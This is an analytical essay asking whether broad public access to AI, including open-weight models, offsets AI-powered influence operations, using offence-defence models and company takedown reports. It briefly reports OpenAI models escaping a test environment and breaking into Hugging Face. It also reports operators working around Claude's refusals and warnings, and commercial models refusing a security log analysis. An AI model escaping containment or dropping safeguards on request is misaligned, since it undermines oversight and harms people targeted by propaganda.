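# Does Widely Available AI Counter Concentrated AI Influence Operations?

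## The claim that widespread AI offsets AI propaganda

An influence operation is an organised effort by a state, company or group (the operator) to shift what people believe or talk about, usually while hiding its role. Such operations are much older than AI, but labour costs used to limit them. An operator who wanted a thousand angry comments under a news story had to pay people to pose as ordinary citizens and write them. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have removed most of that cost. *AI for Individual Rights*, a guide from the nonprofit Human Rights Foundation, which supports dissidents, lists the uses that worry the foundation's staff: pro-regime articles, networks of automated accounts, floods of fake comments, and deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video) of government critics.

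Some people think widespread access to AI can counter AI propaganda. They argue that the public can also use language models to spot fakes, check claims and find information that propagandists want to hide. On this view, the danger lies in AI that only a few people can use, and the remedy is to give more people access to it.

### Open-weight models

Much of the argument depends on how developers release their models. A language model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that are set during training and determine what the model writes. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private, and users send their questions to the developer's servers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them by further training, called fine-tuning. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, treats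 the availability of the weights as the deciding test of openness and everything else as a matter of degree. Stanley (2025) gives examples in *Open vs. Closed*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Meta released its early Llama models with little beyond the weights. The Chinese lab DeepSeek added detailed accounts of its methods and a permissive licence, but withheld its training data, which is what somebody looking for a planted slant would most want to see.

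Open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by roughly three to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, matched the score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, had a lag of 177 days. Labs may have reached those scores sooner with models they keep private. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, used a different index and found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for hacking skill.

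Those figures describe the largest open models, which few people can run at home. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on a widely used index in September. The best open model that fits on one server trailed by ten points, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip trailed by twenty-three. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on consumer hardware catch up with the frontier within a year. So a citizen with a good home computer may be up to a year behind a ministry that rents the best model available.

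### The argument and the people who make it

The strongest version of the claim assumes that any government wanting AI for propaganda will get it, because it can train models in secret or buy them. Restricting public access therefore limits the biggest operators much less than it limits everyone else. A state already employs writers, designers and investigators, while activist groups and small newspapers mostly do not, and capable AI can do that work for them. If only a few companies supply that AI, those companies, or governments that pressure them, can slant the assistant, so people also need models that nobody can change without their knowledge. On this view, spreading capable models widely, including their weights, should leave the public less exposed to propaganda than keeping them scarce.

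Different advocates support different parts of this argument. The Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) argues that AI may strengthen activists, the weaker side, "maybe even asymmetrically so", because tyrants already have public-relations firms and investigators and dissidents have neither. It considers the latest open-weight models good enough to put the two sides on an equal footing. Most of its examples, though, concern activist groups' internal work, such as building software, drafting donor reports and turning staff meetings into strategy documents. A better-run group can presumably publish more, but the foundation gives no figures on whether the people whom regimes target with propaganda read any of it.

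In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that AI assistants increasingly stand between people and everything they read, that no assistant is free of bias, and that a handful of American and Chinese companies make the leading ones (transcribed in Belshaw, 2026, *On the importance of Open Source AI*). Democracies need many assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun told the VivaTech conference that without that variety, "Democracy is in big trouble." LeCun's project, Tapestry, would have institutions around the world train one open model together, each keeping its own data, and then adapt it to their needs.

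This is a good answer to the worry that a single company could slant the one assistant everybody uses. It is a weaker answer to a foreign ministry with ten thousand fake accounts, because a variety of biases does not make any assistant better at recognising those accounts. LeCun also counts governments among those who would adapt the shared model, and an authoritarian state could tune it for its own citizens as easily as a university could tune it for a minority language.

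LeCun made an earlier and more combative version of the claim in January 2024, when he told TIME that misuse would come down to "my good AI against your bad AI" and that openness would keep the good side ahead. Asked what happens if attack is easier than defence, he answered that the models available then gave no real help with bioweapons. That does not settle whether attack is easier than defence in persuasion.

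Stanley argues for open models on civil-liberties grounds, because outsiders can test them for censorship or political bias and sometimes fix it. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, would not discuss subjects the Chinese government suppresses, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the search company Perplexity retrained a copy to remove the restriction. Outsiders could not have retrained a closed model this way.

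### The July 2026 letter

The most widely backed statement on this side is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published on July 24. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed it, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. The signatories argue that open models support competition and give customers control over their own systems. They also argue that cyberattackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable strength to detect, simulate and respond to threats. They concede that developers cannot control a model after releasing it and that altered versions are hard to trace.

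The letter does not mention propaganda. Citing it for the claim requires an inference that treats propaganda operators like hackers and the public like security teams. The analogy is weak. An engineer who finds a software flaw can patch it for everyone who installs the fix and test whether the fix worked, but there is no equivalent for a rumour. Propaganda targets the judgement of people who did not ask for protection and may like the rumour. Security staff protect their own systems for a living, whereas the defender against propaganda is often someone scrolling on their phone. Proof that open models help security teams would therefore be weak evidence that they help voters resist propaganda.

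Commercial interest runs through the debate as well. As Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out, Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money from models that only they can run. (OpenAI signed anyway.)

### The reply: operators can download models too

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that the company had never sought a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. But once a model's weights are released, developers can hardly put guardrails on it or monitor its use, and they cannot withdraw it. Amodei also rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He gave the example of biology, where an attacker might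 quickly make a weapon from a virus and defenders would need years to respond.

Like the letter, Amodei's reply does not discuss propaganda, so applying it here also takes inference. Part of it supports the other side. Amodei most fears an authoritarian government with the strongest models, and calls it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights are open. If so, a rule against open weights would not disarm the largest operators. It could still affect small ones. CSET warns that malicious actors can fine-tune open models for disinformation where the developer cannot see them, and some operators already run such models.

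Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded to the objection that widely available AI can be misused in a 2024 manifesto reported by TIME. He argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less. That may hold for a gang of swindlers, but when a government runs the influence operation, the bad actor is the one with more computing power, and the same reasoning gives it the advantage. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said at the time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent".

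### Access and control

Both sides tend to conflate public access to AI with public control of it. Access means being able to use a capable model, including one that a company runs and can change. Control means being able to decide what a model does and says, and to keep it running when others object. Chatbots have reached more than a billion users by the Human Rights Foundation's count, so access is already common, but control is rare.

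Two incidents in 2026 show that widely available AI can be withdrawn or can refuse a task. In June a US export-control order restricted access to two of Anthropic's models by users' nationality. Anthropic could not apply such a rule on a shared cloud service, so it temporarily switched both models off worldwide, according to The Next Web. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models for download. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so its staff used open models that they could run themselves, Axios reports. A journalist who asks a company's chatbot to analyse a batch of extremist posts might get a similar refusal.

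Users can also have different degrees of control over the AI they use. The Human Rights Foundation's guide for dissidents starts with proxy services, which pass a question to a company's model without revealing who asked it, though the company still decides what the model will answer. Encrypted services run open-weight models on rented servers so that the provider cannot read the conversation. A model on the user's own device gives the most control, but the foundation acknowledges that such models are less intelligent than the best commercial ones. Setting one up also takes some skill. Even developers, who are better equipped than most people to handle such problems, report difficulties with open models. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27 percent named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge and 23 percent named the complexity of deployment.

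A model running on a user's own laptop keeps whatever its maker trained into it. Stanley doubts that retraining like Perplexity's can thoroughly fix this, especially if the maker removed unwelcome facts from the training data at the start. Most people could not retrain a model themselves and would have to trust someone else's version. Schneier's *AI to Aid Democracy* instead proposes a publicly run model as an independent source of information. That might suit a country that trusts its public broadcaster, but it would make matters worse where the government itself runs the influence operation.

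### Three routes and four conditions

A public with AI could offset an operation by detecting it, correcting it, or getting round it to other information. Detection means recognising that a post, image or account is fake or belongs to a campaign. It does not show whether the content is true, and a detector of machine-written text would miss posts by an operator's paid human writers. Correction means checking a claim and giving people an accurate answer, whoever wrote the original. Getting round an operation means reaching sources that the operator does not run, for example by using a virtual private network (software that reaches websites a government has blocked) or by asking a chatbot about something the local press leaves out. This matters most where the operator also controls the local media. The ACLU cites the photocopier, which Soviet dissidents used to pass on forbidden texts, as an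 older example of a technology used this way.

Each route works only under four conditions, which take a different shape in each case.

| Condition | Detecting | Correcting | Getting round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool works | It catches new kinds of fake and seldom flags genuine items | Its answers are accurate and change minds | It stays reachable and leads to independent sources |
| People use it | They check items they have no reason to doubt | They ask before they believe or share | They want outside news enough to take trouble, and sometimes risks, to get it |
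| It reaches those exposed | The warning appears where the fake appears | The answer gets to people who saw the claim | Its users include people who rely on the operator's media |
| The operator does not gain as much | Operators cannot use the detector to polish their fakes | Operators cannot produce false arguments faster than others rebut them | Operators cannot block the tool or fill it with their own material |

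The last cell covers chatbots that repeat propaganda, a failure that would turn the remedy into another channel for the operator.

Because the conditions multiply, a low value for any one of them can remove most of the benefit. Suppose that a share *r* of the people exposed to an operation have the tool, that a share *u* of those use it for this purpose, and that it cancels a share *e* of the operation's effect on each user. The fraction of the effect that remains is 1 − *rue*. If wide release of the same technology multiplies the operator's effect by *g*, the total becomes *g*(1 − *rue*), and the public is better off only when that is below 1. With invented but generous figures, in which 90% of people have the tool, 20% of those use it, and it halves the effect on each user, the remaining effect is 0.91. If the same release increases the operator's effect by 10%, the total returns to about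 1.

The sum is crude and can be too low or too high. A single reporter who exposes a network of fake accounts can protect millions of people who never use a detector, provided that the platform then removes the accounts. But the people who check claims may be those propaganda would not have fooled, in which case the tool's average effect overstates how much it protects people.

The two camps disagree mainly about the value of *g*, which should count only what an operator gains because the public also has the models. That gain may be close to zero for a state that trains its own models, in which case even modest uptake would leave the public better off. It could be large for a small group that could not otherwise obtain a model without guardrails.

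### What would count as evidence

The strongest support for the claim would come from a study of people who were exposed to a real influence operation and free to use or ignore an AI tool. It would need to show that people with access to the tool ended up with more accurate beliefs than similar people without it, and that the difference lasted after the operator had time to adapt. Most research covers only part of this. An experiment that makes participants read an AI's correction measures the correction's effect on them (*e*), but not how many people would choose to use the tool. A survey of chatbot use measures uptake but not *e*.

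Evidence against any of the four conditions would weaken the claim. Detectors might fail on new fakes, hardly anybody might use the tools, the people who use them might already have been sceptical, or operators might gain more from the same models than their targets do. A low *u* would be especially damaging, because better models would not necessarily raise it. One successful route would still support a narrower claim, for example that AI helps people get round censorship but does nothing against large numbers of fake comments.

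Testing whether the public needs control of AI as well as access to it requires a separate comparison, between people using a company's chatbot and people using a model they run themselves. If both groups resist propaganda equally well, access is enough, and the dispute over open weights matters little here. But if companies or governments alter, restrict or withdraw hosted tools during elections, wars and protests, when influence operations are most active, the public also needs control, and counting the billion people who can open a chatbot today overstates how well the public is defended.

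## Models of attack and defence in persuasion

Nobody can directly observe *g*, the operator's gain from widely released AI, but models can show what it depends on. Military scholars study the offence-defence balance, which is roughly how much a defender must spend to cancel what an attacker achieves with a given amount of money. Economists study rivals trying to persuade the same person. Most of this work predates ChatGPT, so applying it to AI propaganda takes some care.

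### Share of voice

Suppose an operator and its opponents compete for attention on one subject. The operator has a budget *A* and produces *a* messages per unit of money. The defenders, who might be journalists, fact-checkers or ordinary users, have a budget *D* and produce *d* messages per unit. If readers come across messages at random, the operator's share of what they see is

*aA* / (*aA* + *dD*)

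and the defenders have the rest. Now give both sides a tool that makes them *k* times as productive. Each term grows by the same factor, the *k*s cancel, and the shares stay where they were, although there are now *k* times as many messages.

This is the simplest form of the idea that widely available AI offsets AI propaganda. Even here the extra volume can do harm. Goldstein and colleagues point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) that some operators only want to draw attention away from an unwelcome story, which they can do without persuading anyone. If the operator, the defenders and ordinary users each post 100 messages, ordinary users account for a third of the total. If the operator and the defenders then post ten times as much while ordinary users post the same amount, ordinary users' share falls below 5 percent.

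The formula also assumes that AI helps both sides equally. In *Verification Required* (2026), AI models play a game in which one tries to persuade and another, the listener, can pay to verify claims before deciding. The best persuaders tended to be poor listeners, and the best listeners were comparatively weak persuaders, so an operator and a citizen with the same model may get different amounts of help from it. They also won't always have the same model. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that success in persuasion will come to depend on access to the most powerful systems. That would be a reason to make good models widely available, and to worry about people who rely on models that run on a home computer and are about a year behind.

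### The cost of checking

Correcting an invented story takes more work than writing one, because the corrector must first find out what is true. In an illustrative example, each side has 100 units of resources, writing any message uses 1 unit, and checking a correction uses another 4.

| | Cost of a false message | Cost of a correction | False messages | Corrections | False messages per correction |
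|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Writing 100 times cheaper, checking 5 times cheaper | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.8 = 0.81 | 10,000 | about 123 | 81 |
| Writing and checking both 100 times cheaper | 0.01 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 |

In the middle row, the defenders publish six times as many corrections as before, but their share of all messages falls from 17 percent to just over 1 percent. Even if writing cost nothing, checking at 0.8 units per correction would limit them to 125 corrections. With equal budgets, the number of false messages per correction is 1 plus the cost of checking divided by the cost of writing. AI therefore reduces the defenders' share whenever it cuts the cost of writing by a larger factor than the cost of checking.

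The example is too pessimistic about defence if operators repeat claims, because defenders need to check each claim only once. Suppose the 10,000 false messages in the middle row contain only 50 different claims. Checking them takes 40 units, leaving 60 units, enough for 6,000 corrections. With 125 different claims, checking alone would use up the budget. A lot therefore depends on whether operators write many versions of a few claims or invent many different ones.

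Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reported wages and quotas at Russian propaganda outfits to estimate that a human-written post costs about $0.44 on average. A model-written post cost between $0.0006 and $0.024 at the prices of the time, so full automation cut the cost roughly fortyfold. But Musser expected most operators to have a person review each post before publishing it, which would limit the savings to about 70 percent even with a highly reliable model.

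In the example, if writing becomes 70 percent cheaper for both sides and checking becomes five times cheaper, the operator can afford 333 messages and the defenders 91 corrections, or fewer than four false messages per correction, compared with five before AI. The operator's need for human review protects the public here, but it may not last. Musser noted that operators who only want to distract people may not care about the quality of each post, and models have become far more reliable since 2023.

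Musser's estimates also cover only the cost of writing, and running a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts. If writing made up a third of an operator's costs, making it a hundred times cheaper would let the same budget run an operation only about one and a half times as large.

### What open weights are worth to an operator

Musser's model gives a rough dollar estimate of the part of *g* that comes from open weights. A company that hosts a closed model can watch for propaganda and shut the operator's account, which delays the operator. If the company had a 10 percent chance of catching the operator on each post, the operator would do better going back to human writers. Over ten million posts, monitoring could cost an operator up to about $3.5 million. But if the operator can switch to an open model that is 90 percent as good, even ideal monitoring would cost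 the operator less than $250,000.

So open weights might save a very large campaign about $3 million, which is a small sum for a state. However, Musser also found that even states running many large campaigns a year would be unlikely to save money by training a model specifically for them. This weakens the assumption that governments will have propaganda models regardless of which models are public, since some governments would presumably download the same models as everyone else.

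### When both sides spend more

In the share-of-voice formula, doubling both budgets leaves each side's share unchanged, but in other conflicts it can favour one side. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) studies this using contest success functions, which give an attacker's expected success for any given investments by attacker and defender.

In one example, Garfinkel and Dafoe model an attacker and a defender who search independently for unknown flaws in software. Each unit of effort finds one flaw, and the attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has not found it too. If the program has ten flaws and each side puts in one unit, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. The figure is 2.5 at five units each, 0.9 at nine, and zero at ten, because the defender has then found every flaw. Equal increases in effort therefore help the attacker at first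 and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where small armies leave gaps along a border that larger armies can fill.

They list four conditions that are together enough to produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
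- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Interceptors sometimes miss, and a warship cannot pack them closely enough to block every gap because they would get in one another's way. If each interceptor stops its target half the time and the two sides fire equal numbers, then on average five of ten missiles get through, and fifty of a hundred.

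Propaganda resembles the missile case if each claim is a point to defend. A computer program has a limited number of flaws, but a propagandist can always invent another rumour, and correcting a rumour does not necessarily stop people believing it. Giving defenders better AI might not fix this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of a highly capable protein-predicting model that cannot easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker model. Zuckerberg's argument that institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less depends on persuasion being different from this example.

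Defence has better prospects if it only has to cover the posts people actually read. A person reads a limited number of posts a day, and an assistant could in principle check all of them, which newsrooms could never do for every feed. This is the best theoretical case for giving everyone capable AI. It also implies an earlier period in which operators concentrate on people who have no assistant or do not use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's work to organisations with weak computer security, stresses that the later benefit arrives only if defenders invest; for the public, investing means using the assistant.

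### Who gains from publication

OpenAI announced its text generator GPT-2 in February 2019 but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to write fake news and fake reviews. Critics responded with ideas from software security, much as the July 2026 letter on open weights later did. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that holding the model back was futile.

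*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps defenders more than attackers. The answer depends partly on whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. For defenders, it also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

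Publication matters most to those who can use the research but could not have produced it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Among operators, this excludes states with strong AI researchers, and Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging the danger by those states alone. Among defenders, it excludes the big platforms, which employ many AI researchers. A small propaganda firm and a local newspaper could both be in the zone, so publication could help each of them.

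Shevlane and Dafoe think attackers will often gain more than defenders because AI misuse tends to exploit habits that people cannot easily change. In one case, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the phone. This exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody wants to change. Warning the public about fake text is also a poor remedy if it makes people distrust true reports.

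Detection may not solve the problem of AI-written fake news. Researchers at the University of Washington built a model called Grover to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. When they first filtered Grover's articles with their detector, the ones that got through were harder to catch, unless the detector could train on many new examples. Attackers could therefore use a public detector to select fakes that are more likely to escape detection.

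Their tentative conclusion is that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software security. It concerns research from a time when detectors were the main AI defence against machine-written text. A chatbot that can look up a claim and explain the evidence is a different kind of defence, which also works on lies written by people. But it would still be hard to spread, because people would have to get into the habit of checking. More recently, *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls the overall balance between attack and defence unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may speed up attackers as well.

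### When competition brings out the truth

Economists offer a more hopeful view, in which a listener who hears from several self-interested parties may learn the truth even if none of them cares about it, much as a judge learns from opposing lawyers. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985; journal version 1986) works out when this happens if the parties can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify whatever they say.

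Competition may be unnecessary if the listener is shrewd and well informed. Suppose restaurants receive hygiene grades from 1 to 5 and may choose whether to display them. Those with a 5 will do so. Customers then assume that a restaurant without a sign has at most a 4, so the 4s display their grades too, and so on down the scale. This reasoning fails if the listener is naive or ill-informed, and competition does not generally make up for that. It can if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because a fact that hurts one side helps the other, which will bring it up.

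Later work drops the assumption that the parties start with private knowledge. In the standard example, a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a defendant is guilty and will convict at 50 percent or more. The prosecutor chooses what test to run and must report the result honestly. The prosecutor does best with a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Half of the people it flags are guilty, so the judge convicts all of them, and the conviction rate is 60 percent. If a defence lawyer can order any further test, the lawyer will choose one that separates the innocent from the guilty, and the judge will learn whether the defendant is guilty.

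Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can either increase or reduce the information revealed. They identify a condition that guarantees, whatever the parties want, that competition reveals at least as much as collusion would. Roughly, each party must be able, on its own, to add to what the others reveal and bring about any more informative outcome that is possible. The defence lawyer with unlimited tests meets this condition, but a newspaper that cannot see the ministry's records does not. A companion paper, *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2016), finds that more competition tends to reveal more when every party can run any test.

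Experiments give the theory some support. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that two rival senders revealed more in total than one. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) extends this kind of model to several AI advisers, none of which fully shares the user's aims, and studies how competition among them can still serve the user. It comes closest to formalising LeCun's argument that democracies need many assistants. But its advisers commit in advance to how they will communicate, which a covert propagandist does not do.

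Influence operations break the assumptions behind most of these results. Operators can lie, and they hide who they are, so the audience cannot allow for their interests. Hiding also lets one party pose as many. Suppose a reader thinks a rumour has a 10 percent chance of being true, and each independent post repeating it multiplies the odds that it is true by 1.5. After ten posts from apparently independent accounts, the reader should put the chance above 85 percent. If one operator wrote all ten, they should count as one post at most, which would raise the chance only to about 14 percent. A tool that showed the ten accounts were linked would protect this reader even if it could not tell whether the rumour was true.

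AI could move real arguments closer to the economists' conditions by making it easier for readers to verify what they are told. *Verification Required* found that making claims harder to verify, or verifiable for only one side, gave persuaders the advantage and led listeners to worse decisions.

### Attention, reach, delay and coordination

The economic models usually assume that the listener hears everyone, whereas the share-of-voice formula accounts for limited attention. Under that formula, a reader who sees fifty posts on a subject would find about eight corrections among them before AI, but on average fewer than one in the scenario in the middle row of the table. The operator's volume matters much less to a reader who asks an assistant about a claim, because the answer does not have to compete for a place in the feed.

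The formula also assumes that every message reaches the same number of people, but real audiences vary widely in size. If each of the 10,000 false messages reaches ten people and each of the 123 corrections comes from a newspaper and reaches ten thousand, the corrections get twelve times as many views. Where the operator runs the television channels, the false messages get more views. The formula can allow for reach, and for any truth advantage (a tendency for accurate arguments to persuade more than equally skilful false ones), by multiplying each side's output by its reach and persuasiveness. In the middle row, with equal reach, a correction would have to be 81 times as persuasive as a false message for the two sides to have equal effect. Only experiments can show how large any truth advantage is.

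The analysis so far does not account for time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, and although they suspect that more rounds would not change the pattern, they had not explored this in depth. For rumours, delay could matter more than cost. Suppose the share of a rumour's eventual audience that has not yet seen it halves every six hours. A correction published after an hour could reach 89 percent of the audience before the rumour does, but one published after a day could reach only 6 percent. AI that checks claims quickly could therefore help a great deal even if it never matched the operator's output. Records from platforms such as X can show how quickly real corrections arrive.

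Defenders must also coordinate, which is much easier for an operator with one budget and one plan. Suppose the defenders' 100 units belong to a hundred people with one unit each. Before AI a correction costs 5 units, so none of them can afford one. With AI it costs 0.81, so each person can make one and the total rises from 0 to 100, a bigger change in relative terms than the newsroom's rise from 20 to 123. This favours public access. But if each person picks one of a hundred rumours at random, about 37 rumours will go unchecked while others are checked more than once.

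People may also leave checking to others. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosing verifiable information is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more. The listener can then be worse off with more informants. Easier checking should weaken that temptation, though it will still take time that people could spend on other things.

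A platform can solve some of these problems for all its users at once by removing a network of fake accounts. But Goldstein and colleagues note that platforms struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the model's developer helps them trace the text. Developers of open-weight models can rarely give that help.

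## Reports on how influence operations use AI

Measuring what operators gain from AI requires records of real operations. The public record consists mostly of takedown reports, which AI companies publish after banning accounts that used their models for propaganda or crime. Company investigators can read what an operator asked a model to do, sometimes before anything goes online. They then search for the finished articles and posts and judge how far they spread.

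OpenAI and Anthropic both rate that spread on the Brookings Institution's six-category Breakout Scale. Category One covers content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories cover content that reaches other platforms and wider audiences. Few of the operations that OpenAI tracks rise above Category One or Two, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

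### Two false fronts

OpenAI's October 2026 report *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two operations that had spread much further. OpenAI rated the Russian operation, which it called Dark Clark, a 5 and the Iranian one, which it called Bogus Bylines, a 4.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research body in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Publicly, it studied the Indian diaspora in the region and was led by Mia Clark, who did not exist. The operators hired Latin Americans to do real research, apparently without telling them who employed them. The operators mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of the work touched on politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

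The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they wrote reports for an unidentified superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them making campaign material with its models. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). In one faked recording, Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulted Ecuadorians. In another, which the operators released during protests in Bolivia, a water company employee warned that the government was about to shut off the supply to La Paz.

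The main evidence for the high rating is that the Bolivian government denied the water story and fact-checkers took up other claims. But an official denial is hard to interpret, because it is also a defence against the operation, and a nervous government may deny a rumour that few people have heard. Some of the operation's other successes are even harder to confirm. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) lists schools that the operators tricked into holding events useful for anti-Ukrainian propaganda. Part of what OpenAI knows about such stunts comes from the operators' own reports to their boss, which they had reason to exaggerate.

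The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles under their names to editors about the war between the United States and Iran. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. One busy freelancer could write that many, six or seven a month, without AI. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches, draft internal reports and produce batches of social media comments in English and Persian. The comments drew few likes or replies. The articles could have reached more people, since one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but CyberScoop reports that they often drew little response too.

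OpenAI commented that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described an earlier case, in which accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. That operation relied on AI-written posts and an invented index of national sovereignty. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that OpenAI put it at the lower end of Category Three. Dark Clark, whose unwitting employees did most of the original work, scored two categories higher. Two cases are too few to show that the human work explains the higher rating, but they give no sign that AI does.

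### Borrowed audiences

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes nine influence operations that used Claude models, though none used Anthropic's strongest models. The table lists five of the nine alongside OpenAI's two October cases.

| Operation | What the operators used the model for | Rating | Where the content appeared |
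|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark (Russia) | Internal reports, translation, scripts for faked audio | 5 | Social media, then fact-checks and official denials |
| Bogus Bylines (Iran) | Polishing articles, pitching editors, comments | 4 | About a dozen online outlets |
| Russian media coordinator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts, forged documents | 4 | A radio station, Telegram and local news outlets |
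| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Campaign plans, manuals, posts in six languages | 3 | Channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards, and other platforms |
| One man's fake-news operation in Bangladesh | Invented headlines and stories | 3 | Several channels on three social media platforms |
| French advertising agency | Rewriting news with a political slant | 2 | Its own websites and linked X accounts |
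| Turkish company's election platform for Malaysia | Voter targeting, fake accounts, invented dossiers | 2 | Its own accounts and fake news site |

Operators who published on their own websites and accounts scored 2, while those who got material onto the radio or into other people's publications scored 4. Part of this pattern comes from the scale, which gives higher scores for moving from one medium to another, so a daily radio slot would count even if few people tuned in. Still, Anthropic's investigators found that most of the content drew little or no genuine engagement, and that it reached the most people when state media carried it by radio, satellite or television. In 2024, OpenAI's investigator Ben Nimmo said that AI helped operators with volume and translation but not with distribution (Michigan Public, 2024). Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation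 and scam networks* reports that OpenAI came to a similar view of Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts. Rybar's impact depended mainly on how many people its accounts reached and how well it coordinated them.

For a state that already owns broadcasters, AI mostly makes existing staff more productive. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used Claude to turn Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. Other outlets then ran the same stories, which made each story seem independently confirmed. In one of these Russian state-media operations, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings.

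Operators also used the models to run their organisations. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator worked through a radio station founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force. The operator had Claude write employment contracts demanding loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, grade the staff's articles, and recommend whom to dismiss. Claude refused to name real people as militants, an accusation that could have led the security forces to target them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead, so the refusal may have protected those people without stopping the story.

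A small operator stands to gain much more, because AI can do work that it had no staff to do. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* gives a baseline from before language models. Around the 2016 American election, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people to produce almost 1,000 items a week, or two to three each. In Bangladesh, one man using 29 Claude accounts generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in support of the Awami League, a party out of power. He intended them for livestreams to rural viewers with limited literacy, and wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". However, Anthropic found no sign that his videos reached beyond the accounts that posted them. The Internet Research Agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook, and researchers still dispute how much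 difference they made.

One of Anthropic's cases also complicates the hope that AI will strengthen dissidents against regimes. An operation aligned with the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, used a shared AI agent to impersonate real people and recruit inside Iran. Dissidents with capable models will not necessarily use them to inform people.

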